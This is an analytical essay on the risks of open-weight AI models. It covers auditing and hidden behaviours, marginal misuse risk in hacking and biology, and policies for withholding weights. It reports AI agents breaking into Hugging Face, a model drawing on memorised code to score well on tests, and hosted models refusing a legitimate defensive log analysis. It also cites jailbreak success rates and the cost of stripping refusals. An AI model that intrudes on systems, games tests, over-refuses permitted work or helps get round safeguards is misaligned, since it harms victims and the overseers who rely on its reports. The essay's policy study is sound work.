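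Anyone who has the weights can run the same biological tests for as long as they like without asking permission. They don't have to trust the developer's statement that it removed dangerous material before training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that such filtering greatly reduced models' biological knowledge in some studies but was ineffective in another, which applied it to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered, so outsiders cannot easily work out why the results differ.

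An outside researcher who has the weights can fine-tune the model to test what it can do, but the results need interpretation. If a little fine-tuning makes the model capable of dangerous work, the developer's statement about it was misleading, because anyone else with the weights could do the same. If it takes a large collection of specialist material, she may have taught the model something new rather than uncovered what it knew. Having the weights also helps her look for hidden behaviour, because she can examine the model's internals, and Lamerton and Roger think such methods might succeed where theirs failed. She still can't screen the training data unless she has access to that too.

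The holder of the weights is therefore best placed to check the statement about biology, and an evaluator with the training data would be best placed to look for a hidden loyalty. None of the three can prove that no hidden behaviour exists. The developer should have said which behaviours it looked for, how it looked, and what it found, so that outsiders with the right access could repeat the search.

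### What open weights do not reveal

Researchers who hold a model's weights can repeat each other's work, because the developer cannot withdraw the model halfway through a study or quietly replace it with a new version. They also don't need the developer's permission to publish. Open models help people test closed ones too. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model.

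A company can publish its model's weights and still avoid much scrutiny. Smith and colleagues note that DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and described its training methods but did not publish the training data. They warn of "open-washing", in which a company gains a reputation for openness while withholding what people need to examine its work properly.

The weights also don't show how a company runs its service. The hosted version may have different instructions, filters and settings, or the company may have fine-tuned it further. A researcher who finds that the downloaded model treats job applicants fairly has not shown that the hosted one does. To check that, she needs black-box access to the service, and preferably the company's records of how it configured the model.

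Publishing a model's weights doesn't let outsiders examine the models that a developer keeps for itself. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even if OpenAI had published the weights of every model it sold, outsiders would have been unable to examine that one.

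According to the technology site The Decoder, METR said after the incident that independent investigators need to be able to run all the models involved, see complete records of what the models did, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Open weights would provide only the first of these, and only for models the developer had chosen to publish.

The number of people who can do the work also limits outside inspection. *AuditBench* used a model with 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 40 times larger, and a group that can afford to run it for a few days may not be able to afford months of fine-tuning and analysis. People with the right skills are also scarce, and developers want to hire them. A small laboratory may learn more from a week of well-supported access to a closed model than from an open model that it can barely load.

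Paris and Rismani offer a more general explanation of why publication may not lead to oversight. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. A car with working brakes can still crash if no warning reaches the driver. Similarly, a model's openness depends partly on who decides what to release, whether there is a way to report errors, and whether people have the money and staff to keep examining new versions.

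Inspection leads to a fix only if somebody looks at the weights, recognises a fault, and reports it to someone able and willing to fix it. If a university finds a hidden loyalty in an open-weight model, the developer may ignore the report, and companies that have already installed the model may never hear of it. Publishing the weights lets outsiders take the first step, but the other steps need funding, reporting channels and some authority to require a response, for closed models as well as open ones.

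### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor with excellent access may still give a poor account if she depends on the company. Casper and colleagues describe how companies in other industries shop around for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion, and how auditors respond by becoming less strict. They also note that METR's early audits of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were voluntary, and that the details of METR's close relationship with both companies were not public.

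METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this dependence works even without a fee. For its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. This was mostly a research expense rather than income, but OpenAI could have refused to provide it. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans for preventing another incident.

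OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

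OpenAI was cooperative in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It also gave them more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents had done. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting and editing the report, though it stands by its conclusions. Banning fees would not solve this problem, because a company still has influence over any auditor that needs its permission to return.

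Financial auditing offers a model for a partial remedy. In the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and avoid specified conflicts of interest. A similar body for AI could choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and decide disputes about what they may publish. Casper and colleagues warn that companies may come to influence the standards used to judge them. The body would need careful design to limit that risk, but companies already have more influence under voluntary audits than they would under such a body.

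### What protects outside researchers and staff?

People whom the developer never invited find many of the faults in its models. Charnock and colleagues, citing the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argue that outside reviewers have less of a conflict of interest and bring methods and expertise that a developer's own staff may lack. But a researcher who tests a hosted model without an agreement has little protection. She has to try to get round the model's safeguards to find out whether they work, and this looks much like misuse in the developer's logs. The developer may close her account, which ends the research, or accuse her of breaking its terms of service.

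A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith, avoid harming anyone and responsibly report what they find. A developer can promise this protection itself, but it can also withdraw the promise or decide that a researcher did not qualify. A law would be more dependable, but it would need to define good faith narrowly enough that a criminal could not claim, once caught, to have been doing research. People who study open weights on their own computers have no account to lose, although they may still have to comply with a licence.

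A company's own staff often know the most about its models, and they are also the easiest to punish. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

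The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, and they urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

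Someone who hasn't seen the messages or the policy cannot tell which account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss staff who reveal secrets, even to an auditor, and an auditor does not need every secret. The researchers may also have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because the subject was safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders may well say less to the next investigator.

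Protecting staff from retaliation matters for any audit that relies on interviews, because employees who fear for their jobs will leave out what the auditor most needs to hear. Before an investigation begins, the company and the auditor could agree in writing on what employees may disclose and how to handle doubtful cases. Someone outside the company would have to hear complaints of retaliation, since otherwise the company would be judging its own conduct.

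## How much misuse does releasing the weights add?

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know the marginal risk, which is how much the release would add to the harm people can already do with existing models and tools. For example, a fraudster who uses an open-weight model to write convincing emails could probably have used a closed one or paid somebody to write them, so blaming the release for every such email would overstate its effect.

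### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, but fears that extortionists will use it against hospitals.

1. Identify the threat. "Hackers might misuse it" is too vague to investigate. "Gangs with little technical skill will use it to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom" is specific enough.
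2. Estimate the existing risk. Such gangs already attack hospitals with tools they buy and specialists they hire, and some of them succeed.
3. List the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and police work, and judge how well they hold up.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The developer needs some reason to think that gangs would succeed more often, or at lower cost, with this model than without it.
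5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition. Hospitals might be able to use the same model to find their own flaws first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that a gang can afford the hardware to run the model.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most of the studies had skipped some steps, and that the evidence was too thin to establish the marginal risk for many of the threats people worried about. Fake sexual images of real people were an exception, because downloadable image generators had made them much easier to produce and defences were poor.

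The fourth step depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with. If it picks the best closed model running without filters, the release may look as if it adds no misuse. But a gang can buy only the filtered version, from a company that may notice what the gang is doing and close its account. Compared with that version, a less capable open-weight model may still add a good deal of misuse.

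### How small additions accumulate

Kapoor and colleagues used a world without open models as their baseline because they wanted to know whether such models add risk as a group. A developer deciding whether to release a single model usually compares it with everything already available, including other developers' recent open-weight models. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

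As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and each of ten releases raises that number by 5%. The first release adds five attacks a year and the tenth adds about eight. After all ten, the total is about 163, even though each developer could truthfully have said that its own model added only 5%. A rule blocking any release that added more than 10% would have allowed all ten.

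The risk from real releases may not compound so neatly, because a model no better than its predecessors adds little risk and hospitals may improve their defences in the meantime. But open releases come quickly, and in mid-2026 they moved the baseline almost every month. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 around the end of August.

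A baseline that moves with each release also favors developers who release later. The first developer to publish a model with some dangerous ability adds all of the risk, and a rival that publishes an equivalent a week later can say it added none.

Developers could correct for this by reporting two comparisons, one with the best alternatives available on the day of release and one with those available on a fixed earlier date, such as the start of the previous year. The second would show the total rise. No single developer could use it to decide whether to release a model, since withholding one model out of ten removes only a small part of the total.

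### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the public evidence on the fourth step concerns hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly measured the gap between open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 tasks suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight required ten years in the field. The open model GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

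AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI concluded from the two kinds of test that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

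AISI considers the network result weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months is misleading when progress is uneven. If closed models have just improved a great deal, an open model four months behind may be further behind in ability than one that trailed by eight months when progress was slow. Something like this happened in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever with the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

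Cheaper runs also let an attacker try more targets. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable on that network than a mid-range closed model seven months older, but it might still be better value for someone attacking many badly protected companies.

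When Kimi K3 came out, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. They used the simulated network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs scripts in Google's Chrome browser. A model is given a known flaw and scored on how far it gets towards a working attack. The table gives the results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) and from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

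| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once somebody had given it access. They called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

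The institutes tested the American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so the right-hand column shows what the models can do without those safeguards, which is more than a paying customer could get them to do.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness may come from its training data. If Moonshot trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as the White House alleges, that data would have contained few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block them. This is speculation, but it would mean that filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones. The delay would be short, since a developer can train a model in the skill directly.

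### GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, partly on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of those closed models scored higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench.

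GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", which is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, a large budget and the right expertise could have attempted something similar. Testing an open model on the day of its release can therefore understate the risk, because other people may improve it later.

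Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6% and GLM-5.2 on none. Differences as small as 50 against 56 could easily be chance.

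One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. On this evidence, an open model repeated April's jump in under five months, which is within the range AISI measured in July.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its report renewed a wider dispute with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). But others without that interest have reached similar findings about the model's ability. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already, on 17 September, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was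 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trails the leading models. Irregular had seen closed models make the same kind of progress from December 2025 onwards, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind than Anthropic's comparison implies.

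Irregular also found that a model can score well by remembering the code it is tested on. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes an alteration easier to spot. Closed models do this too. Real attackers look for flaws that no earlier version of the program would reveal, so tests built on well-known code may overstate how much a model would help them. Z.ai's CyberGym score could have the same weakness, since that test uses known flaws.

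### What the models refuse to do

A model's ability adds to misuse only if attackers can get it to help them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators sent the model 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Publicly known tricks did little to get round its refusals and often made its answers less detailed. The evaluators then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, and it refused none. Defenders routinely prove that flaws are exploitable, so a model that refuses only when users state a malicious purpose will also help attackers who don't reveal theirs.

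This probably explains why a second evaluation looks so much worse. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint British and American evaluation, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

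Z.ai said it would offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions only to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported at the launch. But Fasano and colleagues got past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on, though the comparison may overstate Claude's advantage because Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences well.

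Other closed models do worse. The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the refusals of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that each worked across many subjects. An attacker who can use one of these methods gains less from an open model than the refusal tests suggest, at least until xAI or Google fixes the weakness or bans the account.

CAISI's tests also understate how easily people can misuse an open model, because they measured only what users could obtain by asking. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's refusals altogether costs about $1,200, which might deter a casual user but not a gang that expects a ransom.

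### Who gains from open weights?

Hackers who work for a rich state gain the least, because they have expertise and other sources of tools. They may also be able to steal a closed model's weights, which would give them a frontier model without the developer's external filters. Publishing a model they had already stolen would add little to what they could do. It would still add to what everyone else could do, unless the thieves had already posted the weights online. Someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

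Ordinary criminals may gain more. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that criminal groups are mostly not held back by any single difficult task. A private model could help them with many ordinary tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading across it, with no company watching. If he is right, comparing models on the hardest exploits misses much of the added risk, because a weaker model that nobody monitors may be more useful to a gang than a stronger one whose developer monitors its use. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is partly consistent with this, since GLM-5.2 did best on limited, well-defined tasks.

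### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these tests measures harm. The simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers built in a route to the target. A gang that breaks into a real company still has to avoid detection, extract a payment and launder the money.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, made the main reply to Anthropic's warning. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), he argued that the case for banning open models had weakened because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often discover break-ins long after they happen.

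Investigators also have trouble telling which model an attacker used. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of criminals and spies misusing Claude, including an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations that it attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It could write these because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips leaves no such record with Z.ai. Documented cases will therefore overstate closed models' share of misuse, and nobody knows by how much.

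The reported cases at least show that keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious misuse or accidents. For example, OpenAI models whose weights were private broke into Hugging Face during a test.

There is less evidence about the misuse of open models. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An agent here is a program that directs a model and gives it tools. The report is weak evidence about open weights because an open-source agent can use a closed model.

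In late October, Lambert (2026) began to reconsider in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He describes a flood of serious software flaws that people had started to call "Black October", and takes it as the moment when the risks from AI hacking began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on emergency security teams may be a sign that the system is working, since they are busy fixing things. But a disclosed flaw is not an attack, and we can't tell from the flood how much open-weight models contributed to it, because people using closed models find flaws too.

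The best-documented misuse of open weights is the creation of child sexual abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, reported that offenders were making them with downloadable image generators on their own computers. The evidence linking the images to these generators is strong because the charity's analysts studied a forum where offenders discussed their tools. Open weights gave these offenders a model they could alter and use unobserved, which they could not have had through a hosted service.

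There is good evidence that weights released in 2026 gave unsupervised users hacking abilities they did not have a few months earlier, but hardly any evidence of how many additional attacks followed.

### Biology

In biology, a model might help someone make and spread a dangerous disease. Attackers would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so a model may help them less than it would help hackers, for whom it can do most of the work. But the possible losses are much larger. A hospital can restore its computers from backups after a cyberattack, while a new disease can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine.

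Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a determined, well-funded attacker could make the model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. The biology version did slightly better than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little risk, and went ahead.

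This was a marginal-risk argument, and a better one than most because the researchers tested what the model could do after being modified. It also shows how one release can change the baseline for the next. OpenAI argued in part that other companies' open models were already nearly as capable, and the next developer could then make the same comparison with gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is now out of date. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025, eight months after o3. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent, one of its closed products, as high-risk in biology. An open-weight model with late-2025 abilities may therefore have passed the threshold below which OpenAI considered gpt-oss safe to publish.

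That has not been established. General ability is only a rough guide to laboratory skill, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place rather than repeating OpenAI's worst-case experiment. It found that the model answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. The evaluators scored willingness and detail but did not check accuracy, and a detailed wrong answer might hinder an attacker. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model and did not answer questions from the technology site TechCrunch, according to The Next Web.

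Researchers would get better evidence by giving some novices the model and others only a search engine, then comparing how far each group gets with harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. They would have to repeat these trials as models improve, preferably before each release.

A developer also cannot rely on watching for attacks in biology, as it might with fraud or extortion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a deliberate pandemic that kills ten million people has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, which averages to 1,000 deaths a year. Ten releases that each raised that chance by 5% would add about 630 deaths a year to the average, but almost every year would still pass without a pandemic.

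## Does withholding a model delay attackers or defenders?

OpenAI's models spent five days attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models they were. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and it had reduced their usual refusals so it could measure how well they could hack.

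Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused a large part of this work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

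Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own computers before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Others went further. David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, as Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) reports. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said that all defenders needed more powerful models without restrictions. But a safeguard's benefit depends on how many attacks it stops, and one break-in by a different company's models can't show that. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) adds that in other recent attacks, hackers got models to help by pretending to be defenders. A provider that believed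 everyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in would also help attackers.

The case shows that safeguards can delay a defender without hindering the attacker. It is weaker evidence about publishing weights, because Hugging Face could already use Opus and Fable. A filter stopped it, and a provider can lift a filter for customers it has checked. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access, but only after the attack had ended. The intruder didn't depend on anybody's release policy either, since the more capable of the two models OpenAI named was an internal prototype. Nobody has measured how long the refusals delayed the investigation, or whether Opus without its filters would have done the job better than GLM-5.2.

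### Three groups and four policies

The usual argument for withholding a model is that it buys time, which is only useful if it holds up attackers more than it holds up the people defending against them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets out equations for working out who waits longest. They cover three groups:

- sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can look for another route to a comparable model
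- opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble for it
- dispersed defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source programs and the staff who look after a hospital's computers

In Commey's equations, a developer chooses among four policies. It can keep control of the model, either by hosting it or by giving access only to chosen users. It can give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. It can publish the weights immediately with trained-in safeguards, which sophisticated attackers will remove but casual ones may not. Or it can publish the weights with almost no safeguards.

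If the developer keeps control, the other groups look for substitutes. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival's release. Commey combines these routes into one rate for each group, written λ. At a rate of 0.95 a year, a group that still has no substitute has about a 0.26% chance (0.95/365) of getting one on any given day. It therefore has a 99.74% chance of not getting one that day, and about a 39% chance (0.9974^365) of going a whole year without one. In general, the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years.

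This gives a simple measure of what publication adds. By time t, a group would have had the capability anyway with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the weights raises that probability to 1. If the capability is worth q to the group, publication has therefore added

q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q·e^(−λt).

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute (a rate of 0.95 a year), and dispersed defenders take about 17 months (0.70 a year). The table shows where they stand after one year, assuming the capability is equally useful to everyone (q = 1).

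| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute anyway | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | about 0% | about 1.00 |

Publication helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because more of those attackers would already have a substitute, but it helps opportunistic attackers twice as much as defenders. People who say that secrecy only hurts defenders are comparing defenders with sophisticated attackers alone. If a unit of capability did as much harm in the hands of either group of attackers as it did good in the hands of defenders, publication would add 1.39 units of harm and 0.50 units of protection. Anyone arguing for publication has to show that defenders get much more out of a model than opportunistic attackers do, or that safeguards stop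 most of the opportunistic attackers.

### When the same formula favours withholding

With different rates, publication can instead help attackers more than defenders. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, then after one year publication has added e^(−0.2), or 0.82, for attackers and e^(−1.5), or 0.22, for defenders. Attackers gain 3.7 times as much because most defenders had already found substitutes.

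The effect of withholding a model also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. Commey gives a case in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, publication has added 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, so it has still helped attackers slightly more.

Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more can also depend on the date chosen. In Commey's baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to sophisticated attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, publication adds more for the attackers during the first seven months and more for the defenders after that. Two people who accept these numbers could therefore disagree about whom publication helps if one is worried about the next six months and the other is planning for the next three years.

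At the other extreme, a state may already have an equivalent model. Withholding this one then takes nothing away from the state and may deprive defenders of a tool. In that case, Commey's condition for publishing is that the yearly gains, minus the yearly harm from extra opportunistic misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate ρ expresses how much less a later benefit or harm counts than one today. At Commey's rate of 0.35, publishing with a one-time loss of 10 units would require a net gain of more than 3.5 units a year.

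The weakest assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently, because the most likely substitute for a closed model is another developer's open-weight model, which becomes available to everyone on the same day. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, so a developer that withholds a model may delay all three groups by about that long. Once that open model is released, withholding the closed one makes little difference. The rates matter most in the months before then, when a thief or an approved customer has the capability and a volunteer programmer doesn't.

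Even then, attackers and defenders may not start using the model at the same time. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, and a criminal group could rent them before a hospital's managers had approved the expense.

### How long does a head start have to be?

A defender-first window is meant to give defenders the benefit of a model without giving it to attackers at the same time. It works only if the defenders finish protecting themselves before the attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

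μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In the baseline, selected defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year, or after about five months on average. With attackers at 0.95 a year and a window of one year, the first part is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the second is 0.968, which multiply to about 70%. If defenders instead need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers only three months (λ = 4), the same one-year window succeeds 11% of the time. Making it longer hardly helps, since even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine.

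The table applies the formula to shorter windows and adds a case in which only the defenders are slow.

| Length of window | Defenders need 5 months, attackers 13 | Defenders need 2 years, attackers 13 months | Defenders need 2 years, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 months | 42% | 10% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% | 10% |
| 12 months | 70% | 26% | 11% |

Slower deployment of fixes is enough to cut a one-year window's chance of success from 70% to 26%. A developer may therefore do more good by paying people to write and install fixes than by waiting another six months to publish.

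Fixing flaws is slow. Five months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for selected defenders, the security company VulnCheck calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the flaws found. Anthropic attributes the bottleneck to the human effort of checking and repairing each one. Many of the remaining flaws may be minor, so this figure can't be converted directly into a deployment rate, but it suggests that an average of five months is optimistic for software maintained by volunteers.

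The formula also describes only one typical defender. If a large bank has a 70% chance of having protected itself, we can't apply that figure to a small hospital that never received the model. The hospital may benefit indirectly if the bank's staff find a flaw in a program they both use and the hospital installs the fix. Otherwise, the hospital gets the model only when the window ends, at the same time as its attackers.

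### Which policy comes out best?

Commey compares the four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, discounting later ones and subtracting a one-time penalty for anything irreversible. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of publishing at once with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and publishing with minimal restrictions last. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum set for the window in the calculation.

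Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the value of openness. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages show how often each policy was best within the ranges Commey chose, not how likely it is to be right, and they depend heavily on those ranges. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. Publishing with safeguards was best most often with all three sets of ranges, but its share fell to 33.4% with the widest.

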